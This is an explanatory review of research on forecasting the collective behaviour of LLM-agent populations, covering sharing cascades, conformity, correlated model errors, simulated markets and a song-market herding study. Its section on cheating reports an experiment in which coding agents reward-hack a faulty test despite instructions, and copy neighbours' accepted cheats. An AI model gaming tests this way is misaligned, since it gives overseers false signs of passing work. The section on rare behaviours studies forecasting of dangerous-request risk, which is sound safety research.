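Forecasting a group's behavior from tests of single members is easier with AI agents than with people. A person who answers the same question 200 times gets bored and remembers earlier answers. A language model keeps no memory between separate queries, so researchers can put it in exactly the same situation hundreds of times and count the answers, then change one detail and count again. If an agent gets the same prompt in a population, it will give each answer with the same probability as in the test, whereas people may act differently outside a laboratory.

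Most of these experiments study agents that influence one another but don't compete. The agents share posts, settle on a word or argue about a statement, and none of them loses when another makes the same choice. In a market or on a crowded road, an agent can gain by doing what the others don't, and its owner has a reason to change it once others can predict what it will do. Researchers could apply the same methods to competing agents, but they can't assume the same accuracy.

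### Measuring one agent's response

In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) studied how far a post spreads through a social network. They told each agent to act as a social media user who wants to maximise engagement. They showed it a short political post, told it how many of the accounts it followed supported the post, and asked it whether to share the post. All the agents used mistral:7b, a small open model.

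The researchers first measured f(m, k), the probability that an agent shares the post when m of its k contacts have shared it. They asked the agent 200 times for each combination of m and k, with k up to 155, which took about two million queries per post.

In the simulated network, an agent gets another chance to share each time one more contact does. The probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have is therefore

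F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k))

If the first three chances are 10, 20 and 30 percent, the total is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50 percent.

The next step is a mean-field prediction, which replaces each agent's actual contacts with average ones. If s is the share of agents who have the post at the start, and q is the probability that a contact has shared it, then

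q = s + (1 − s) × (average chance that an agent shares when each of its other contacts has shared with probability q)

The forecaster starts with q at zero and repeats the calculation until q stops changing. For example, suppose every agent has ten contacts and shares a post once three of them have. If 5 percent of agents start with the post, q settles at about 7 percent and the post stops spreading. If 10 percent start with it, q rises to 15, 22, 39 and then 77 percent, and soon almost every agent has shared it. The tipping point is therefore a starting share between 5 and 10 percent.

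Baumann and Starnini compared such predictions with full simulations of 1,000 agents that queried the model anew for every decision. They used three kinds of network and usually ran 100 simulations for each starting share. The predictions closely matched both how far the posts spread and the starting share at which they began to spread widely, although two of the four posts spread slightly earlier than predicted.

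The experiment's design partly guarantees the close match. The agents had no memory and received only the post and two numbers, so f(m, k) described them completely. The experiment shows that a complete description of one agent is enough to forecast 1,000 of them, but it leaves open whether anyone could describe an agent with a memory and a detailed personality as completely.

### Why the fraction alone misleads

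An agent's probability of sharing a post depended on how many contacts it had, as well as the fraction of them who had shared it. Recording only the fraction would save a forecaster most of those queries but miss this effect. When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared a post, the probability was at most 0.01, but when 20 of 100 had, it was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. Agents with more contacts became more likely than not to share a post once a smaller fraction of their contacts had shared it.

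| Number of contacts | Fraction needed |
|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% |
| 50 | 18–29% |
| 152 | 8–12% |

To see how much this matters, Baumann and Starnini averaged the response curves for all the numbers of contacts in a network and gave every agent the resulting curve. In the network with a few very well-connected agents, most agents had three to five contacts. Only 11 percent had ten or more, but because their numbers of contacts varied so widely, they supplied 94 percent of the weight in the average. Under the averaged curve, posts would take off from almost any starting share, but in the full simulations they needed a starting share of between 5.6 and 14.7 percent.

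The averaged curve can also underestimate sharing. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post about gun rights, the agent shared it 82 percent of the time, but the curve predicted 45 percent. In a sparse network, where most agents have few contacts, the curve therefore failed to predict a cascade that reached most of the population. Since the direction of the error depends on the post, a forecaster can't fix it with a standard correction.

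### What a lone agent doesn't reveal

An agent's choices can also depend on its past encounters. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), pairs of agents repeatedly chose between two words and scored points when they matched. Each agent remembered its last few encounters. The researchers extracted the model's probability of choosing each word for every possible memory, which let them simulate very large populations without querying the model again.

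An agent's preference before its first encounter poorly predicted what its group would settle on. Agents from four model families started with nearly the same preferences between the words "her" and "his", but populations of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while those of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his". The models differed in how they reacted to particular histories, which a test with an empty memory can't detect.

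Larger populations were more predictable. In one comparison of four population sizes, GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", and "African" won 63 percent of the time in the smallest population, then 72, 98 and 100 percent as the size increased. An early lead gained by chance can decide the outcome in a small group, but chance averages out as the group grows, so a mean-field calculation can predict the winner. The population size needed for near certainty ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

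### How large can a group be and still agree?

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, gave agents a choice between two meaningless labels, A and B. One at a time, agents saw a list of everyone else's current choices and made their own. The probability of choosing A closely followed

P(A) = ½ × [1 + tanh(β × m)]

where m is the share choosing A minus the share choosing B, and tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which they call the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. If 60 percent of the group has chosen A, an agent chooses A 60 percent of the time when β is 1 and 77 percent of the time when it is 3.

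Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which atoms tend to line up with one another while heat disturbs them. If β is below 1, no lasting majority forms. Complete agreement requires more. In a unanimous group, each agent breaks away with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents will usually have at least one dissenter unless

β > ½ × ln N

The threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. In most of the models, β also fell as groups grew, so groups above a certain size could hardly ever agree completely. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the sizes are weak evidence about current models.

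A group that can't agree completely may still be easy to forecast. If β is 2, a group of 1,000 will almost never be unanimous, but the formula predicts that about 98 percent of its members will settle on the same label.

Agents usually prefer some opinions to others. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, allowed for this by replacing m with m + h, where h measures the preference. They fitted β and h for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. If β is 2 and h is 0.1, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses its preferred opinion 60 percent of the time. But if nearly all the agents start with the other opinion, the group keeps it. With the same β, the group would switch to the preferred opinion only if h were above about 0.27.

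To test this boundary, the researchers started groups with 95 percent of agents on the side they did not prefer. The boundary correctly separated the groups that stayed there from those that returned to the preferred side. A forecaster therefore needs to know where a group starts as well as how its members respond.

### Groups that argue

El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, applied similar mathematics to discussions. They ran 9,600 communities of 32 agents, each with its own personality or area of expertise. The agents debated maths problems with two possible answers, or political statements, for eight rounds. Each agent exchanged messages with particular others, which the prompt labelled friendly or unfriendly. The researchers modelled an agent's next answer as

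probability of "yes" = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

x = own leaning + a × (sum of friendly contacts' answers) + b × (sum of unfriendly contacts' answers)

where "yes" counts as +1 and "no" as −1. For GPT-4o mini on political statements, a was 3.00 and b was −0.47. If an agent has no leaning and a single contact who says yes, it will say yes 95 percent of the time when the contact is friendly and 38 percent when the contact is unfriendly.

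El and colleagues estimated these weights from discussions they had already observed, not from tests of isolated agents, and then used them to predict discussions of new questions. Because agents rarely changed their minds, always predicting no change would be right most of the time. The scoring therefore gave equal weight to four cases: switching to yes, switching to no, staying at yes and staying at no. The table shows the scores for GPT-4o mini on random networks the researchers had not used for fitting. Forecasts of the whole discussion used only the agents' initial opinions.

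| Forecasting rule | Politics, next round | Politics, whole discussion | Maths, next round | Maths, whole discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50.0% | 64.0% | 50.0% | 55.0% |
| Own leaning only | 48.9% | 48.9% | 49.3% | 49.3% |
| Pull towards the group average | 59.2% | 57.2% | 65.3% | 55.5% |
| Friendly and unfriendly contacts | 86.3% | 77.2% | 85.0% | 65.9% |

The full rule did far better than the group average, which again shows that it helps to know what each agent sees. It also worked on other types of network and on communities of 64 agents that mixed two much newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In these mixed communities, it scored 80 to 82 percent for the next round and 67 to 70 percent for the whole discussion.

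Errors build up over eight rounds, and 65.9 percent is not much better than guessing. The rule does not use the content of the messages, and it overestimated how many agents would keep changing their minds. It was better at predicting how often group outcomes would occur, such as a majority that lasts or one that changes sides. The predicted frequencies were off by an average of about 3 percentage points for maths and 5 for politics. When the researchers repeated a discussion with the same agents, network and question, it often ended differently, so even a perfect rule could have given only the odds of each outcome for a single group.

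### Patterns on a social network for AI agents

Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents, opened in January 2026. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by about 185,000 active agents from its first eight months. They measured patterns in the whole population but did not forecast them from tests of single agents.

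Activity on Moltbook was very unequal. Above 100 comments, posts became only about 2.3 times rarer with each doubling of the comment count, compared with eight times for returns with a tail exponent of 3. New comments also slowed regularly as posts aged, with a ten-hour-old post receiving them at roughly a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. Human social media shows similar patterns, except in upvotes. Posts with ten times as many comments have about ten times as many upvotes on Reddit, but had only about six times as many on Moltbook.

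Several of these patterns were stable enough to forecast. Posts from February to August lost attention in much the same way, even though the number of weekly active agents had fallen by more than 90 percent from its peak of 124,000. Other patterns changed. The number of comments per post closely followed a power law at launch, but a log-normal curve fitted the full eight months better.

It is unclear how much of this activity was autonomous. De Marzo and colleagues cite an investigation by the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered agents. People also write their agents' instructions, and Moltbook could not check whether an agent was acting alone. De Marzo and colleagues argue that there was too much activity for people to have directed each interaction. That is probably right, but simple scripts can post without a person or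 a language model making decisions. The researchers excluded the 0.8 percent of posts that spam accounts had flooded with about 10 million comments, roughly half of all comments collected.

Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, found little conversation in Moltbook's first three and a half days. About 93.5 percent of comments received no reply, and 34.1 percent of messages were exact duplicates. Very unequal activity can therefore appear even when agents barely respond to one another. It may not require much reasoning either, since De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, used simple models in which agents copy what they see to reproduce similar patterns among agents on a public wiki.

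### Forecasting rare behaviour

A developer may care less about what agents usually do than about something they do once in a million requests. A test with 1,000 requests will probably miss it, but a popular model can receive billions of requests a day.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated such risks by measuring the probability that each request would produce the unwanted behaviour, even if it hadn't yet done so. They then looked at how this probability grows as one considers more extreme requests. If p is the probability for the most dangerous one in n requests, their method assumes that

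−ln p ≈ C / n^c

for large n, where C and c are constants estimated from the ten most dangerous requests in the test. Suppose −ln p is 12 for the most dangerous one in 100 requests and 9 for the most dangerous one in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies −ln p by 0.75, which gives the last two rows of the table.

| Most dangerous request in | Probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.0006% |
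| 1,000 (measured) | 0.012% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.12% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 0.63% |

The researchers tested this with requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, the share was 72 percent. The average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very wrong. A log-normal curve fitted to all the requests did worse, with an average error equivalent to a factor of about 250. Its forecasts were too low 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the main method.

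Small risks can add up over many requests. If 500,000 requests each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing harmful instructions, the chance that at least one does is over 99 percent.

The method extrapolates in the same way as estimates of extreme returns, but a developer with too little data can make more requests, while market crashes can't be produced on demand. Its main weakness is the assumption that later requests will be like those in the test, because people who want to misuse a model will look for requests that work better. The study's forecasts also extended to at most a thousand times the size of its test data.

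### Choices in a new situation

When the situation changes, an agent's past behaviour may reveal very little about its next choice. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, proved this for an agent that always chooses what it expects to work best. They assume that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the setting where it was observed, and that an observer can see its choices and their results but not its reasoning.

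In their example, an AI system chooses treatments for patients, some of whom have a particular blood pressure level. Doctors want to use it for patients taking a second drug, which brings every patient's blood pressure to that level. Two beliefs about how the disease works can fit everything the system has seen and done so far but lead to opposite treatments for the new patients, and an observer can't tell which belief the system has.

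Sometimes the record is enough to rule out a choice. In the simplest case, where treatments either work or fail, the observer can be sure that the system won't choose treatment B if there is a treatment A for which

P(this blood pressure and success, after A) + P(this blood pressure and failure, after B) > 1

Suppose that 90 percent of past patients had this blood pressure, and that among them A worked for 80 percent and B failed for 60 percent. The sum is 0.72 + 0.54 = 1.26, so the observer can rule out B. If only 40 percent had it, the sum is 0.32 + 0.24 = 0.56, and the system might choose either treatment. In this simple case, if half or fewer of the past patients had this blood pressure, no results could rule out either treatment, however many patients there were.

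Bellot and colleagues also show that observing the agent in several settings can narrow the possibilities. But if the agent learns that something has changed and the observer doesn't know how, the observer can't use past behaviour to rule out any choice.

These are limits on what an observer can guarantee, but a forecast may often be right without a guarantee. Anyone who can query the agent can avoid much of the problem by testing it in the new situation, as Baumann and Starnini did for every number of contacts in their networks. A trading firm usually can't test a competitor's agent this way.

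## What happens to averages when agents share a model or copy one another?

The average of a large group is usually easier to predict than any one member, because individual surprises cancel out. If 10,000 people each flip a coin, the share of heads will be between 49 and 51 percent about 95 percent of the time. But surprises cancel only when they are unrelated. AI agents often run on the same model, read the same news or see one another's choices, which can make many of them depart from a forecast in the same direction at once.

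### How correlation limits an average

Suppose N agents each make a choice with variance s², and the average correlation between two agents' choices is r. The variance of their total is N × s² for the agents themselves plus N × (N − 1) × r × s² for the pairs. Dividing by N² gives:

variance of the average = s² × [r + (1 − r) / N]

Only the second term in the brackets shrinks as the group grows. For a yes-or-no choice at even odds, s² is 0.25. The table shows the standard deviation, in percentage points, of the share of agents that choose yes.

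| Agents | Independent | Correlation of 0.01 | Correlation of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 7.1 | 12.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 11.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 5.0 | 11.2 |

A correlation of 0.05 between agents is hard to notice in any one pair, since the two would make the same choice 52.5 percent of the time instead of 50. But it makes the standard deviation of the average of 10,000 agents more than 20 times as large as it would be if they chose independently, and adding another 990,000 agents barely reduces it.

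Another way to express this is the number of independent agents whose average would vary as much:

effective number = N / [1 + (N − 1) × r]

This never exceeds 1/r, however large N becomes. For a correlation of 0.05, the limit is 20. The blocs in the shared-resource game were an extreme case, with a correlation of 1 inside each bloc.

For a forecaster, r should include only what the agents share that the forecaster doesn't already know. Nearly all the commuters that ran on GPT-5.4 mini took the same road, and this similarity made their average easy to predict. Similarity causes trouble when agents react alike to something nobody foresaw, such as tomorrow's news or a question that misleads them all. Feedback is a separate problem, because agents that copy one another can become correlated even if they have nothing else in common.

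### How often do different models make the same mistake?

Errors on test questions are the best-measured kind of shared surprise, and copies of a single model share many of them. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, notes that a model given the same prompt makes the same systematic mistakes whatever the random seed. With an error correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones.

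Language models can share errors even when they come from different companies, so their opinions are not fully independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guesses. On another, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

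Two later studies converted such correlations into effective numbers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to pick the better of two answers.

| Group | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
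| Nine models from seven families (Guneet Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |

At a correlation of 0.39, adding more models could not raise the effective number of independent models above about 2.6. All nine of Guneet Kohli's models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such questions would have been less than one. Human annotators had higher effective numbers, between 4.0 and 5.8 on three sets of questions.

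Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found a question that all 37 of its models got wrong in the same way, and attributed such agreement to flaws in the test. Wrong reference answers raise the measured correlation most for accurate models, which make few other errors. By a rough calculation, if 4 percent of the reference answers were wrong, and three models made independent errors on 4 percent of all questions, their measured error correlation would be about 0.46. The 0.56 for the three strongest models could therefore overstate how closely their errors are related. Wrong reference answers probably explain much less of the agreement among the small models, which made far more errors. When Hossain and colleagues corrupted up to 10 percent of the reference answers, the small models' correlation rose only from 0.21 to 0.23.

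The cause of the similarity is also in dispute. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) attributes it to preference training, which steers models towards answers people prefer. In its markets of ten trading agents, all ten were right or all ten were wrong far more often than they would have been if their errors were independent. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a finding that ten forecasters trained this way are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. But when Hossain and colleagues applied a form of preference training to three small models, the models' error correlation fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15.

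Correlated errors also make voting less useful. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 percent.

The average correlation between agents' errors can understate how often they are all wrong at once. Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same 330 maths problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2 percent. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted 2.1 percent. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be from 3 to 8 percent, but even the low end is above the prediction. The formula for the variance of an average is still correct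 in such cases, but it gives little information about extremes, much as volatility alone gives little information about how often crashes occur.

### When shared views move a market

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, looked for the same problem in trading decisions. Seven models each responded to 64 market situations. The researchers removed the part of each decision that followed the gap between price and fundamental value, then measured the variance of what remained. It was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over any number of models could not reduce it below 0.010. More capable models shared more of this remaining behaviour.

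Shared behaviour wasn't harmful by itself. In simulated markets where traders had accurate information, prices followed fundamental value more closely as language models replaced random traders. Ross and colleagues then showed all the models commentary claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high. When all the traders were language models, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. An outsider could have predicted the direction of that error from what the traders were reading, but not from knowing only which models they used.

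Saurabh Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, applied these measurements to savings. The study simulated a market in which AI agents manage investments for many clients. The agents follow fixed rules instead of running language models, but the similarity of their views comes partly from Ross and colleagues' results. In the model, 40 percent of the variance of an agent's view is specific to the client. Of the rest, 48 percent is common to all AI providers and 52 percent is specific to one provider. The correlation between two clients' agents is therefore

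r = 0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × H)

where H is the chance that two randomly chosen clients use the same provider. One chatbot had 80.5 percent of worldwide usage in September 2026, which puts H at 0.66 and r at 0.49. However many clients there are, their agents then have the variety of about 2.0 independent investors. Even if no two clients shared a provider, the figure would be only 3.5, because the part common to all providers would remain. Saurabh Kohli calls this limit the "monoculture floor".

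The floor had almost no effect on how far the agents pushed the whole market down. An agent that favors one share usually sells another to buy it, so agents with shared views crowd their clients into the same shares without taking them out of the market. Market-wide selling came mainly from automatic rules that cut clients' holdings when volatility rose or losses passed a limit. Spreading clients evenly over ten providers did not change the size of the worst five-day falls the agents caused, but varying the rules' settings from client to client made those falls 52 percent smaller.

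Forecasting an average therefore requires knowing how correlated the agents are in the quantity being averaged, which here is net selling rather than opinion. Saurabh Kohli built an index from the agents' total trading, market volatility and the price impact of trades. Measured in the first half of a simulated economy's history, the index predicted the size of the worst falls in the second half with an out-of-sample R-squared of 0.56, compared with −0.01 for provider concentration. The test used 240 economies with widely varying settings, but one simulator produced them all, and the index relies on that simulator's own rule for price impact. The simulation also leaves out investors who might anticipate the agents' selling and could make the falls smaller or larger.

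### How copying preserves an early accident

An urn experiment shows how feedback alone can create correlation. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back along with another of the same colour. After a few thousand draws, the share of red balls hardly changes, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. The standard deviation of the settled share across repeated experiments is therefore 29 percentage points.

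Any two draws have a correlation of 1/3, and the formula for the variance of an average then gives the same standard deviation of 29 points. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, the first draws matter less. The correlation is then 1/21, or about 0.05, and the standard deviation is about 11 points, the same as for the 10,000 slightly correlated agents.

The final share becomes much easier to forecast after the early draws. For an urn that starts with one ball of each colour, the typical forecast error falls from about 29 percentage points before any draws to about 7 after the first 30.

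### Forty-eight songs in parallel worlds

In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested this kind of feedback on people in an experiment called Music Lab. Visitors to a website could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Only some visitors saw how often others had downloaded each song. The researchers ran several separate copies of the market, called worlds, to see whether the same songs would succeed in each.

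In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 168,480 agents running on 13 language models. They used 48 newly generated songs, so that no model could have learned from its training data which ones were popular. Each agent received a short description of a person, including age, country and favourite kinds of music. The agent saw the 48 titles, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend.

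Each model had 17 worlds, in which every agent used that model. In one world, 1,440 agents chose songs without seeing any recommendations. In eight worlds, each with 720 agents, the agents saw how many recommendations each song had received so far, with the titles in random order. In another eight, they saw the same information with the titles ranked by number of recommendations. Agents acted one at a time and only once, so early agents influenced the counts that later ones saw.

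Without feedback, each song's share of recommendations was nearly the same in two random halves of the 1,440 agents, for all 13 models. The agents' common model affected both halves equally, so it did not make these shares hard to predict, and one trial run would have been enough to forecast the next.

With feedback, the worlds moved apart for every model. In most models, the gaps were larger when songs were ranked by popularity than when agents saw only the counts. To find out how much the outcome depended on the first few agents, Hashemi and colleagues compared two predictors of a song's popularity. One was its share among the first 30 agents, which they used to predict its share among later agents in the same world. The other was its appeal, meaning its share in the world without feedback, which they correlated with its share among all the agents in a world with feedback.

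| Population | Counts only: appeal | Counts only: first 30 | Ranked by count: appeal | Ranked by count: first 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Music Lab) | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Average of 5 reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Average of 8 other models | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |

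The first 30 agents' choices predicted later agents' choices better than the songs' appeal did in 12 of the 13 models when agents saw only the counts, and in all 13 when songs were ranked. For Gemma 3 4B, a small model, later agents reproduced the early ranking almost exactly, and a song's appeal hardly mattered. For GPT-5, later choices correlated strongly with both early choices and appeal, so the early favourites were mostly songs that its agents would have liked anyway.

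In the word-matching game, larger groups were more predictable because chance leads averaged out before they could take hold. A larger population might not have helped here, because the first few agents act before anyone else, however many come later.

### Are language models worse than people?

When participants saw only the counts, worlds differed from one another more for all 13 models than for people. When songs were ranked, they differed slightly less for Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 than for people. People also recovered better from a bad start. In 15 of the 16 human worlds with feedback, choices were closer to the songs' independent appeal in the second half than in the first. For language models, this change averaged about zero when songs were ranked.

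But the people and the agents also did different tasks. People listened to music by real bands, decided how many songs to try and chose which to download. The agents read lyrics, always examined four songs and made recommendations. When people saw only the counts, the songs also appeared in a grid instead of a list. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human results as a rough benchmark and say a fair comparison would require people to do the new version of the task.

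People tend to choose items near the top of a list whatever the items are, and most of the models didn't. Some of what looks like human copying in the ranked worlds may therefore be a habit of starting at the top, which could have hidden part of the gap between people and models.

The comparison between models is more reliable because they all did the same task. The gaps between worlds were nearly twice as large for models without step-by-step reasoning as for those with it. Models that scored higher on a general intelligence index also amplified differences between worlds less, with a rank correlation of about −0.7 in both conditions. This correlation doesn't prove that intelligence is the reason, because there were only 13 models and they differ in many other ways.

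Greater capability seems to have opposite effects on the two sources of correlation. Kim et al. and Ross et al. found that more capable models behave more alike even when they never interact. In the song market, however, more capable models were less influenced by earlier choices. A forecaster therefore needs to know which source matters more before judging whether better models will make a population's average more or less predictable.

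### Cheating that spreads between neighbours

Copying can also undermine a forecast based on tests of single agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Agents solved programming problems in which one test was faulty, and were told not to work around it. When GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated, but 94 percent did after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

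Vaid then connected agents in networks of 256, where each agent could see the latest work of six neighbours. One agent was set up to cheat in every round. On one problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after it began cheating to 30 percent three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. This comparison alone can't prove that agents copied their neighbours, but the separate team experiments support that explanation because they changed only what agents saw.

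The result varied greatly with the conditions. When honest agents in the network posted warnings, only 12 percent of agents were cheating after three rounds. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the experiments that included it, and it reported the faulty test whenever it saw an accepted cheat. A forecaster could try to predict how cheating spreads by measuring how single agents respond to different numbers of cheating neighbours, as researchers did for posts on a social network. The forecaster would have to repeat the measurement for each model and kind of task.

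Most of the experiments started with a planted cheat, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it begins. In a large group, though, cheating might have started anyway. In teams of 256 with no earlier work to copy, 2 of 159 agents cheated, which would be about three in a full team.

### Forecasting the spread of outcomes

Nobody could have predicted which songs would win in a given world of Gemma 3 4B agents, but the eight worlds together give an idea of how much the winners' shares vary. Repeated runs measure the spread of outcomes much as past returns measure volatility. If the outcomes are roughly normally distributed, eight runs give their standard deviation with a typical error of about 27 percent, and 50 runs reduce this to about 10 percent. The market of six different language models formed a bubble in about half of its 50 runs, which allowed the same kind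 of forecast.

Such a forecast applies only to the conditions of the test runs. In the song market, just ranking the titles widened the gaps between worlds in 12 of the 13 models. Many real populations also have only one run, so a forecaster has to estimate the spread from simulations or similar past cases.

When early choices have lasting effects, a forecaster can also predict the outcome of a run from how it begins. In the song market, the first 30 agents made up only 4 percent of each world, but their choices already indicated much of the final ranking. In a financial market, traders acting on such a forecast would soon eliminate the profit from it.
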